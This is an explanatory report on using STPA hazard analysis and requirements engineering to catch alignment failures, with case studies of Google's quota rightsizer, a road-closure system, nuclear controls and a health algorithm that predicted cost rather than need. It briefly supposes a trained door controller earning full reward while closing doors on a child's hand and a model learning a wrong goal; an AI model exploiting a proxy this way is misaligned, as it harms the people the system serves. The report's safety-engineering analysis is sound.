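# Finding alignment hazards at the requirements stage of AI development

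## What requirements-stage hazard analysis is and what it would have to catch

In hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering, engineers work out how a system could cause harm before it does. They do this for aircraft, railways and chemical plants, and they can begin while the system is still only a set of requirements. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Many alignment failures look like the result of someone asking for the wrong thing, which is the kind of mistake requirements analysts look for. But analysing AI systems at this stage is difficult because much of their behaviour comes from training, which happens after the requirements are written.

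A system's life cycle runs from concept through requirements, design, building and testing to operation. Pohl's *Requirements Engineering* describes requirements work as traditionally the first phase of the software life cycle, when informal ideas become a specification. Safety engineers like to start earlier. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches a hazard-analysis method called STPA, begin at the concept stage and cite a 1984 claim that developers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions then. The figure is old, and it is related to the common belief that defects cost more to fix the later they are found (the cost-of-defect curve). Some people deny that machine learning has a separate requirements stage.

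### Requirements, specifications and what joins them

In a 1997 paper, the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished requirements from specifications, which are much the same thing in ordinary speech. A requirement, in their sense, is a statement of what must be true in the world for the people a system serves or affects. A specification is a statement of how the system must behave so that the requirements hold. Zave, summarising the paper, writes that when it comes to requirements the environment "is the only thing".

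*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) illustrates the difference between a requirement and a specification with an example from the textbook author Axel van Lamsweerde. The requirement is that a train's doors stay closed while the train is moving. This requirement doesn't mention software, and software alone can't satisfy it, because the door controller has no direct access to the train's motion and relies on a speed sensor. The specification therefore has to use the measured speed, requiring the controller to keep its output at "closed" whenever that speed is above zero. To conclude that meeting the specification satisfies the requirement, one has to assume that the sensor reads above zero whenever the train moves, and that the doors are shut whenever the output is "closed".

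Zave and Jackson's relation puts this in general form:

D, S ⊢ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, which describe the environment as it is, regardless of what the machine does. S is the specification, and R is the requirements. ⊢ means that one can prove the right side from the left.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, use a traffic light to teach the relation. The specification guarantees that crossing directions never show green together, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. Because a red light cannot physically stop a car, the requirement follows from the specification only if drivers obey the law and their cars work. Even with that assumption, the lecturers admit, the argument is hand-wavy. They tell their students that when the proof fails, at least one of three things is wrong: the requirements are unreasonable,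 the system does too little, or the engineers have assumed too little about the environment.

A proof can also succeed when one of its assumptions is false. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing in which the software blocked the thrust reversers, which are dangerous in the air, until signals such as the weight on the wheels and their rate of spin indicated that the aircraft was down. The runway was very wet and the wheels hydroplaned, so the reversers stayed locked. The pilots could not stop in time, and the aircraft overshot the runway and hit a low hill. The software met its specification, but the assumption that a landed aircraft's wheels spin was false that day. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies Zave and Jackson's relation to machine learning, attributes many failures to assumptions that engineers never stated or that later became false.

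A proof of this kind cannot show that R is missing a requirement. If nobody wrote down that passengers must be able to get out in a fire, a controller that locks them in may satisfy every requirement in R, and the proof will still be valid. The missing requirement has to come from something other than logic, and supplying it is a large part of the purpose of hazard analysis.

### The four steps of STPA

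System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts, so the analyst examines commands and feedback. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) also uses train doors as its worked example, with a slightly older arrangement of the steps.

The analyst starts by identifying losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept. Losses usually include death and injury, but they can also include a failed mission, a leak of private data or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The two are separated according to what designers can control. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can prevent the release of radioactive material that the wind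 would carry. For the train, the losses are someone falling out, being hit by a closing door, or being trapped in an emergency. The hazards are that the doors close on a person in the doorway, that they open when the train is not at a platform, and that people cannot get out in an emergency.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, by which actions, and with what feedback. The door controller can give four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Door sensors report the door's position and any obstruction. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes the same loop, but its controller also receives the train's motion, the train's position and an emergency signal. The diagram can be very coarse. Leveson and Thomas need only one controller, one command and one controlled process to continue the analysis.

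In the third step, the analyst examines each command to find unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command, or the lack of one, that leads to a hazard in a given context. There are four types, and Thomas's train door example includes all of them.

| How a command can be unsafe | Train-door example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No "open" command when passengers must evacuate | People cannot get out |
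| The controller gives it | "Open" while the train is moving | Doors open away from a platform |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | "Close" before passengers have finished boarding | Doors close on a person |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Closing stops before the doors are fully shut | Doors open away from a platform |

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action could occur, or why a safe one could fail to take effect. For example, the controller might close the doors on somebody because its process model, the internal record of the world it uses to select commands, wrongly shows the doorway as clear. That error may come from a broken sensor, a delayed signal, or a signal that the designers never provided for. The analyst can also turn each unsafe control action into a requirement. "The controller gives the open command while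 the train is moving" becomes "the controller must not give the open command while the train is moving".

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. That seems right for the form of a command, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives comes at some moment and perhaps lasts for some duration (a command of the wrong strength counts as one that the controller should not have given). But the proof does not cover the contexts, which determine whether a command is dangerous. Thomas shows how a program could generate the contexts by combining all the possible values of the variables that the hazards mention, here motion, position, emergency and the state of the doorway. The engineers then strike out the harmless combinations.

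This procedure thoroughly analyzes the hazards that people list, but it doesn't add any itself. For example, Thomas marks doors staying shut at a routine stop as "not hazardous" because passengers' inconvenience is not among the losses. If inconvenience were counted as a loss, the same entry would become a hazard. Leveson and Thomas say that analysts who notice an unsafe command that matches no listed hazard should go back and add the hazard, but this still depends on a person noticing the command.

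The procedure can also find requirements that contradict each other. If there is a fire while the train is moving, opening the doors is hazardous, and keeping them shut arguably is too. When giving a command and withholding it both lead to a hazard in the same context, no specification of the controller can be safe, and Thomas's rules flag the conflict for the engineers to resolve. One solution he suggests is to let passengers walk through to the next carriage. That means changing the train rather than the door software, which is far easier to do before the train is built.

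### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods look for parts that fail. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, starts with an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with each component and the ways it can fail, and works up to the consequences. In both, a failure is a departure from what a component is supposed to do, so neither method finds the hazard when what the component is supposed to do is itself the problem.

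The standard illustration is the Mars Polar Lander. As it came down, its legs unfolded, and the sensors in them registered the jolt. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and cut the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, finds that every component behaved as designed. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs would produce false signals, but this was missing from the software requirements.

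An AI system that maximises exactly the reward its developers gave it is in the same position. No part of it has failed, so the lowest boxes of a fault tree would be empty. This makes STPA the more natural candidate for alignment work, though the evidence that it beats the older methods comes largely from the people who develop and teach it. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost, but they cite presentations at their own workshops. The argument from the definition of failure is stronger and doesn't depend on these comparisons.

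### The further link that machine learning needs

*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) presents Zave and Jackson's account, in which requirements engineering is complete once engineers have found suitable assumptions and a suitable specification. What remains is largely the technical matter of implementing the specification. This is reasonable for a door controller that a programmer writes line by line, but for a trained model, getting the system to meet the specification is the hard part.

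Nobody implements the specification of a trained model in the programmer's sense. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes the change: instead of coding a relation between inputs and outputs, developers provide examples of both and let a machine generate the algorithm, so that in supervised learning the data can count as detailed requirements for the component. More generally, the specification of a machine-learning system lies scattered over its reward (the score that training pushes the model to increase), its labels, its data and any written rules. Training then searches for a model that does well by all this on a finite set of cases. Whether the result meets the specification elsewhere is a separate matter, and it calls for a second relation beside Zave and Jackson's:

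M ⊨ S

Here M is the trained model, and the symbol means that M's behaviour satisfies S, both in the situations it was trained on and in those it will meet later. The requirements are safe only if both relations hold and R itself is complete. There are therefore three possible errors, and a company that trained its door controller instead of programming it could make any of them.

It could have a *missing requirement*. For example, if nobody lists being trapped in an emergency as a loss, and the reward doesn't cover evacuation, the controller keeps the doors shut in a carriage full of smoke.

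It could have a specification that does not deliver the requirement. This is *specification misalignment*, in which the objective or rules given to the system differ from what its makers intended. Say the company does require that doors never close on a person, and trains the controller to avoid setting off the obstruction sensor. The sensor misses thin objects, so the controller can earn full reward and still close the doors on a child's hand. The sensor's alarm is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A false domain assumption is also a case of specification misalignment, because a specification that relies on one fails to deliver its requirement.

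In *goal misgeneralization*, the objective was correct in training, but the system learned a different goal that fitted the training data equally well. Suppose the reward correctly penalises opening a train's doors anywhere but at a platform, but the train only ever stopped at platforms during training. "Open when at a platform" and "open when stopped" then earn identical rewards, and the model may learn either. If it learned the second, it would open the doors when a red signal stopped the train in a tunnel.

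Specification misalignment and goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart. If the data are the specification, then a model that fits all the data has met it, and the tunnel accident looks like a gap in the specification. A workable test is to apply the objective, as the developers wrote it, to the new situation. In the tunnel, the reward would have included a penalty, so the objective was right and the model had learned the wrong thing. In the case of the child's hand, the reward would have included no penalty, so the fault was in the specification.

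STPA already makes this distinction. Leveson and Thomas list a flaw in the specified control algorithm and a flaw in its implementation as separate causes of unsafe control actions. They seem to have ordinary software in mind, where a reviewer can check the code against the specification. No one can yet check the weights of a neural network against a specification in any general way.

The method can still help here. Thomas's table of contexts includes the tunnel case, in which the train is stopped with no emergency, it is not aligned with a platform, and a command to open the doors is hazardous. An analyst could use that row to request training runs that include such stops, without any theory of what the model would learn. But the row is there only because the analyst's definition of the hazard includes the train's position. A model might equally learn to rely on the brightness of station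 lighting, and an analyst working from the hazards would have had no reason to include that in the table.

### Superintelligence safety as a requirements problem

*Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2020) applies the requirements view to the extreme case of superintelligence, AI with abilities far beyond those of humans. Kaindl and Ferdigg believed they were the first to describe its safety as a requirements problem. In their view, King Midas specified his wish badly when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and so did the owner of Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, which is told to make paperclips and turns the world into them.

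They find two faults in such requests, ambiguity and incompleteness. Writing the request in formal logic would reduce ambiguity, but someone would still have to connect the logical symbol for "paperclip" to objects in the world, and that step can introduce loopholes. They see no general solution to incompleteness in the current state of their field. They tentatively conclude that it may not be possible to "perfectly" specify requirements to a superintelligence. Citing Bostrom, they add that exactly aligned goals may not be enough, because the builders must also make the system pursue them. This is the relation between M and S. They also observe that current functional safety practice concentrates on functions that fail, whereas a superintelligence could create hazards while every function works correctly, much as the Mars lander did.

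In a short position paper with no worked case, Kaindl and Ferdigg doubt that a specification can be perfect. That doubt is reasonable, but it is less clear how much it matters for hazard analysis, which needs much less than a perfect specification. The requirement "The doors must not open while the train is moving" excludes a hazard even though it leaves out nearly everything about good door service. Kaindl and Ferdigg make a similar allowance, since they expect existing methods to cope with requirements that constrain what a superintelligence is able to do, but to struggle with requirements on what it wants. Incompleteness matters most in the list of losses and hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the hazards to about seven to ten. That is plenty for a train, but it is hard to be confident that ten hazards, even very broad ones, would cover what matters for a system that can do almost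 anything.

### Three questions for any case

After an accident, it is easy to say that a proper analysis would have caught it, because anyone can write the unsafe control action once the doors have opened in the tunnel. To find out whether analysis at the requirements stage could have caught an alignment failure, we have to ask three questions about the failure.

1. Could someone have stated the hazard from what people knew before training? It need not have been likely, and nobody need have known its cause. But if stating it takes a fact that only the trained model revealed, such as an ability no one expected it to have, requirements analysis came too early to help.

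2. Would the method's steps lead an analyst there without hindsight? That a hazard *could* be written in STPA's format shows very little, because almost anything can. Good evidence would be an analysis that predates the accident, or one by people who had not heard of it. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons analysts did not know that an accident had occurred and only STPA found its cause. That is the right kind of test, but they give no details of it.

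3. Could a changed requirement, reward or data set have removed it? For the tunnel the answer is probably yes, since the developers could have added stops away from platforms to the training runs. But an analyst may also foresee, quite correctly, that a model could learn some goal other than the intended one, and have no idea which. A warning like that is true of nearly every trained system, and it doesn't give the developers anything in particular to change.

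## Google's quota system: a missing requirement in ordinary software

Google's experience is a fair test of STPA on ordinary software, which people write line by line. This is an easier case than systems that learn their behaviour from data, so if STPA struggled here, there would be little reason to expect much of it there. Google's engineers first used the method in 2020, and they have since described one outage, and one flaw they caught at the design stage, in enough detail to follow step by step.

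Falzone and Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, explain why the company wanted it. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, used to diagram how data moves between programs and study each outage after it happened. These methods work well for making a system behave as designed, but they are less useful when the design meets every stated requirement and a necessary one was left out.

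### The program that shrank quotas

Google sets quotas on the computing resources that some of its internal software may use. To avoid waste, a program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's usage and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota allows.

In STPA's terms, the rightsizer is a controller and "reduce this service's quota" is its control action. The action is unsafe when it cuts the quota below what the service needs, because the service then runs short of resources. Falzone and Sloss invert this condition to get the safety requirement that the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently requires.

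That sentence doesn't help much on its own, because the rightsizer cannot observe what a service requires. It receives a figure for current usage, which comes from several data collectors and some tricky aggregation logic. The designers have to assume the figure is right, just as the designers of the train doors had to assume the speed sensor was right.

This assumption comes up in the last step, when the analyst asks what could go wrong in the loop. The rightsizer might issue the wrong command despite having good information, or it might get bad information or none. Its command might never reach the quota system, or the quota system might mishandle it. Asking about bad information led Falzone and Sloss to a scenario in which the usage calculation came out too low and the rightsizer, working exactly as designed, shrank the quota to match. Engineers had put a lot of care into the algorithm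 that adjusts quotas, but they understood the path that feeds it much less well.

In 2021, the rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. As a precaution, the system held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in if the number was wrong, but it never notified anyone that a change was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

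Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what is almost certainly the same outage, without naming the system. In this account, a program acting on bad feedback scheduled an unsafe action for 30 days later. Indicators of the coming action existed, but no engineer was monitoring them.

Whoever added the delay had already thought of the hazard, since the only reason to wait is that the new quota might be wrong. But they didn't require that an engineer learn of a pending cut before it takes effect, and without that requirement the delay isn't useful. Falzone and Sloss borrow four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby: a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. The engineers could have acted during those weeks, but they didn't know that a cut was pending.

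So the outage resulted from both a false domain assumption about the usage figure (specification misalignment) and a missing requirement to notify someone. Fixing either would probably have prevented the outage.

The case is weak evidence for STPA, though. Falzone and Sloss do not say when they analysed the rightsizer, and they published years after the outage. They write that the scenario "quickly jumped out" at them, but it would be obvious to anyone who already knew about the outage.

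### A flaw found before there was any code

A better test is a system that Google's engineers analysed before building it. Theo Klein, a reliability engineer on Google Maps, describes it in the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. The program would read a file of current road closures and copy any changes to the map. It looked simple, and everyone who reviewed the design approved it.

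According to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), the problem is that the program compares each new file with the previous one and sends the map only the differences. Suppose that 25th Street first appears in the second file, and the attempt to add it to the map fails. The third file also lists 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and never tries again, and Google Maps keeps sending drivers down the closed street.

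The unsafe control action here is that the program doesn't give the command to create a closure that is in the file but not on the map. This happens because its process model wrongly treats the previous file as if it were the map.

Klein and colleagues stress that no component failed. That seems a little generous, since the sequence of events starts with a failed request, and "what if this request fails?" is the kind of question engineers ask in failure modes and effects analysis. Another method or a more suspicious reviewer might also have found the flaw. Still, the design's actual reviewers missed it, and the analysts found it without an outage to guide them.

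The analysis also took little time. The developers first gave Klein an hour and a half, in which the group found three gaps, and then asked for more. Five engineers spent about 27 hours finding seven design flaws and fixing them, which only required rewriting the design document. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) puts the total at 26 hours, or under four hours per flaw. It estimates that without STPA the same flaws would have taken weeks or months to deal with in testing or after launch. The accompanying chart, which shows repairs becoming more expensive at each stage, is labeled a "coarse characterization" adapted from Thomas's course material.

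### What Google's engineers report overall

Falzone and Sloss report that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems each took weeks of engineer time. They report finding hundreds of scenarios, "with a wide range of impacts", before any of them led to an outage. Engineers addressed some with quick patches and others with planned redesign.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a 2021 report by Falzone and John Thomas, one of STPA's developers, on an earlier pilot that two Google engineers ran part-time for five months. The defects they identified "would likely have prevented at least 4 other major incidents" if the analysis had come first, which presumably means that fixing the defects would have prevented them. If part-time means half-time, the pilot took about five months of one engineer's work, roughly thirty times as much as the road-closure analysis.

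These numbers are hard to interpret. Many of the hundreds of scenarios might never have happened, and the claim that STPA would have prevented the four real incidents is a judgement made afterwards. To settle the matter, we would need to compare the rate of outages in systems that went through STPA with the rate in similar systems that didn't, and Falzone and Sloss don't give that comparison.

In the strongest claim, which is recent, Thomas and colleagues say that STPA several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. If so, these were real predictions, and nobody needs to guess whether the flaws would have caused outages. But they don't say how many cases there were or describe any of them. The claim also implies that nobody fixed these flaws in time.

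Snover, a senior engineer at Google, says the most common finding is broken feedback. The next most common problem is that a system's own engineers can't tell the analysts what it is for. This is useful to learn before launch, because a missing requirement is hard to notice when nobody can state the goal.

Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) lists Google Maps, Google Cloud and the driverless-car company Waymo as users of the method. Getting individual engineers to use it has been harder. Holthaus reports that a three-day workshop filled up within days, but about half of those registered came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems.

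Klein says that his colleagues who use STPA usually complete only about 20 per cent of an analysis, because by then they have found so much to fix. Snover defends this as a sensible departure from the version taught at MIT, which suits nuclear plants and aircraft carriers. It probably is sensible for a map, but Google's results come from partial analyses, so we can't tell from them whether a full STPA would find everything.

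### Comparisons with other methods

The nuclear industry has done more to compare methods. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, sponsored work on six approaches to hazard analysis for digital plant controls. According to a meeting summary from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the work found that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. STPA was one of the four main approaches, alongside event trees and two forms of failure modes and effects analysis. Clark (2019), at Sandia National Laboratories, cites the same conclusion as the reason Sandia combined STPA and fault trees in one process. Leveson and Thomas make stronger claims for STPA in their handbook.

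STPA did better in a blind test on the flow control of a high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into a reactor in an emergency. Operators had run into a problem there in which no component failed. Thomas's slides, NRC's *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), report that STPA identified it. This may be one of the blind comparisons that Leveson and Thomas mention without details.

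A blind test deals with hindsight, but there is still a selection effect, because a problem that turns up in operation has already slipped past whatever analysis the plant's engineers did. Testing STPA on such problems can show that it catches things other methods miss, but not whether other methods catch things it misses. EPRI's work also wasn't wholly separate from STPA's developers, since the NRC's record of a 2013 meeting lists Thomas among EPRI's people.

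Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes a larger exercise in which 59 of the regulator's staff attended some or all of six seminars and four workshops. They learned STPA and used it to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But the exercise was meant to test whether staff could learn STPA, and no second group analysed the same systems in another way. Thomas does cite research independent of STPA's developers in which STPA did better on hazards with systemic causes.

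The staff wrote part of that report, and they were more cautious. They pointed out that the quality of an analysis depends on the competence of the people who do it, and that the NRC had no criteria for judging either the people or their results. In 2022 the NRC held a panel called *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation*. In the announcement, it asked whether there was enough evidence that hazard analysis works and, if not, whether experts at least agreed. In 2023 it ran a case study with two teams on a digital reactor protection system, but only one team did the analysis while the other studied the basics and watched.

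One government project, however, spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing what its sponsors expected. Thomas and Young (2026) audited the project in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, scoring the work on 70 items from an industry standard for STPA. The team had not addressed 57 items, had partly addressed ten, mostly addressed one and fully addressed none; the other two did not apply. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for the analysis.

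They have a point, because a project that skips most of the steps is weak evidence about whether the steps work. The team is also partly excused because the standard came out only in March 2025. But if STPA gets credit for every success and its users get the blame for every failure, no result could count against the method. Thomas and Young themselves describe these engineers as talented and highly educated. A company that wants to use STPA has to consider how well it will work with the people it can get, and that seems to vary a great deal.

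### Could requirements analysis have prevented the outage?

Anyone who knew that the rightsizer cut quotas could have said in advance that it might cut one too far. The designers evidently saw this hazard, since they added the delay.

STPA would probably have led an analyst to the rest without hindsight, though this is less certain. Wrong feedback is a standard thing to check for, so any competent analysis should find the bad usage figure. Finding the missing notice depends on how the analyst draws the control structure. If the diagram includes the engineers as controllers of the rightsizer, the missing feedback to them is obvious, but a diagram of only the software wouldn't show it. Holthaus found that choosing the right level for these diagrams was among the hardest things to teach. The road-closure analysis offers some reassurance, because the engineers who did it found a similar feedback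 flaw from only a design document.

Google could also have removed the problem by requiring the system to alert a service's owners before cutting its quota and to wait until one of them approved the cut. Once this requirement is written down, a programmer can implement it and a reviewer can check the code against it.

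## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Developers can't write a rule like Google's approval requirement directly into a trained model. Instead, they choose a label, the quantity the model learns to predict, and this choice forms much of the model's specification. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used American algorithm with the wrong label. Hospitals used it to find the patients who most needed help, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. This is a clear case of specification misalignment, and it is unusually well documented because the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective.

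### How need became cost

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. It is hard to estimate how much the programme would help each patient, so, as Obermeyer and colleagues explain, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. But insurance records don't record need directly either, so the developers had the algorithm predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

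In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement is that places go to the people who would benefit most, and the specification is to rank patients by future cost. Two domain assumptions connect them: sicker patients benefit more, and sicker patients cost more. The second is true on average, which is probably why it looked safe.

Cost fails as a measure of need for people who have trouble getting care, because medical bills record the treatment patients received, not the treatment they needed. Someone who can't leave work, has no transport or distrusts doctors will have a smaller bill than an equally sick person without these problems. Everyone in the study had insurance, so insurance alone doesn't close the gap. The way doctors treat Black patients may also contribute. In one trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers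 randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

### What the researchers found

The data covered primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, along with age and sex but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

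At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a score that accurately predicted cost would underestimate how sick Black patients were.

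The model met its specification. The developers' objective rewards a low score for a sick patient with small bills, so the fault was in the objective, not in goal misgeneralization. More data or better training would only have made the model better at predicting cost instead of need.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those on either side of it were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is the study's most quoted result, but the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

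A second experiment is a better guide to what the developers could have achieved. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

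| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was better at finding sick patients and somewhat worse at finding expensive ones.

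The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. With this label, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

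### What happened afterwards

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, which owns the algorithm's developer, Optum, on the day the study appeared in print. MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study. When the study was released, UnitedHealth had said that the model was "highly predictive of cost", which was true, and that hospitals were meant to combine it with other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

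Doctors at the hospital in the study corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. Other hospitals may have used the scores more carefully. No outcome of New York's investigation appears to be public, and it isn't clear whether Optum adopted the new label, which the researchers had hoped to include in a later version.

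Federal rules have since changed twice. Section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires health-care organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The cost algorithm used age and sex, so the rule would probably cover it. But the rule focuses on a tool's inputs, and the fault here was in the label. The duty also falls on organisations that generally don't develop the tools themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*.

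A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026), the other parts remain in force, and section 92.210 appears to be among them. In July 2026, however, HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, which cover racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the earlier regulations prohibited discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. They could therefore have covered an algorithm that ignores race and accurately predicts cost, since it has a discriminatory effect without any obvious intent.

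### An STPA of the system before training

The analysis below is an exercise written for this report with the benefit of hindsight. It considers the system after the developers had proposed cost as the label but before they had trained a model.

| Part of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| Losses | Patients get worse when extra care would have prevented it; equally sick people receive unequal help |
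| Hazard | Healthier patients hold the programme's places while sicker patients go without |
| Control action | The developers select the label |
| Unsafe control action | The developers select total cost as the label when some patients with high needs have low costs |
| Requirement | The developers must not select a label that ranks patients lower because they have received less care |

The losses depend on what the hospital thinks the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that it exists partly to save money, and if wasted money were the only loss, the cost label would look much more reasonable. Even then it would be a doubtful choice, because these programmes mostly work by preventing the sudden deterioration that puts people in hospital, rather than by reducing costs across the board. Avoidable cost would be a closer match. Writing down the losses would at least have required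 an analyst to ask the hospital which of these aims it had.

When drawing the control structure, the analyst has to decide whether to include the developers. A diagram of only the running system would show the algorithm sending scores to the hospital and the doctors enrolling patients. It wouldn't show the choice of label as a command, because someone made that choice before the system existed. If the diagram includes the developers as a controller, choosing the label becomes one of their commands, and the analyst has to examine it like any other.

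The third step reveals the problem with the proxy, when the analyst follows Thomas's procedure and combines the possible values of need and cost. When both are high or both are low, the cost label does no harm. When need is low and cost is high, a place is wasted on the patient. When need is high and cost is low, the patient goes without a place. An analyst can write down that last combination without thinking about race.

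But any imperfect proxy produces a combination like this, and developers can't reject every imperfect proxy. They need to know whether the patients in it are a few random exceptions or a large group with something in common. To tell, the analyst needs to know that people with less access to care cost less than equally sick people with more access, and that in the United States many of those with less access are Black. The analyst doesn't need to know the exact gap in dollars.

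The loss scenario then explains how the harm occurs. Suppose a woman with diabetes and failing kidneys has insurance but can't easily take time off work to see a specialist. Her claims are small, so the model correctly predicts another small bill and gives her a middling score. A healthier patient who often visits specialists gets the place in the programme. The woman's doctor receives a prompt to consider her for it but sees nothing urgent in the score. Her disease gets worse, but she still receives little care, so her bill stays small. When the developers compare predicted costs with actual costs, her case counts as a successful prediction.

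The developers in this scenario receive no feedback about health. The rest of the industry missed this problem too. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost label would also have passed conventional validity checks.

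### A published analysis of similar systems

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA to two machine-learning systems with serious social risks. One was a risk score that doctors and pharmacists in many US states consult before supplying opioids and similar drugs, and the other was police facial recognition. The team had no access to the real systems or their data, so it worked from user manuals, patents and other public documents. Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert analysed the drug score, and a smaller group with no sociologist analysed facial recognition.

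For the drug score, the team began with more than thirty possible losses and reduced them to five categories, among them death or injury and unequal treatment. Its main finding was a mismatch much like the one between cost and need. The stated goals were to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses, but the team concluded that the score's actual target was drug diversion, the illegal supply or misuse of prescription drugs. Using diversion as the target assumes that less diversion means fewer deaths, but deaths could rise if patients whom doctors turn away buy more dangerous drugs illegally.

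As support, Jatho and colleagues point out that diversion and opioid prescribing fell nationwide while overdose deaths rose. This is weak evidence because the supply of illegal drugs was also changing. They are also less certain about the target than the finding suggests, because they had to infer it. They mention state manuals that describe key variables as predictive of overdose death, which is much closer to the stated goal.

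The facial-recognition study models the development team as a controller, as in the exercise above. It lists 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, including a failure to define measures of success that cover social and ethical effects. It also calculates that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would misidentify about 5,400 people if police used it on New York City's 5.4 million adults. The study acknowledges that these problems were already well known, and argues that STPA's advantage is that it offers a repeatable way to find them.

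Their tables are less specific than that argument suggests. In the drug-score analysis, the control action "define objective function" can lead to every listed hazard except a leaked score, and the entry for selecting the data set lists the same hazards. A developer who read only this table would learn that a bad objective can cause nearly any kind of harm, but not what was wrong with this objective. The useful finding came from comparing the objective with the system's purpose, which is part of the first step.

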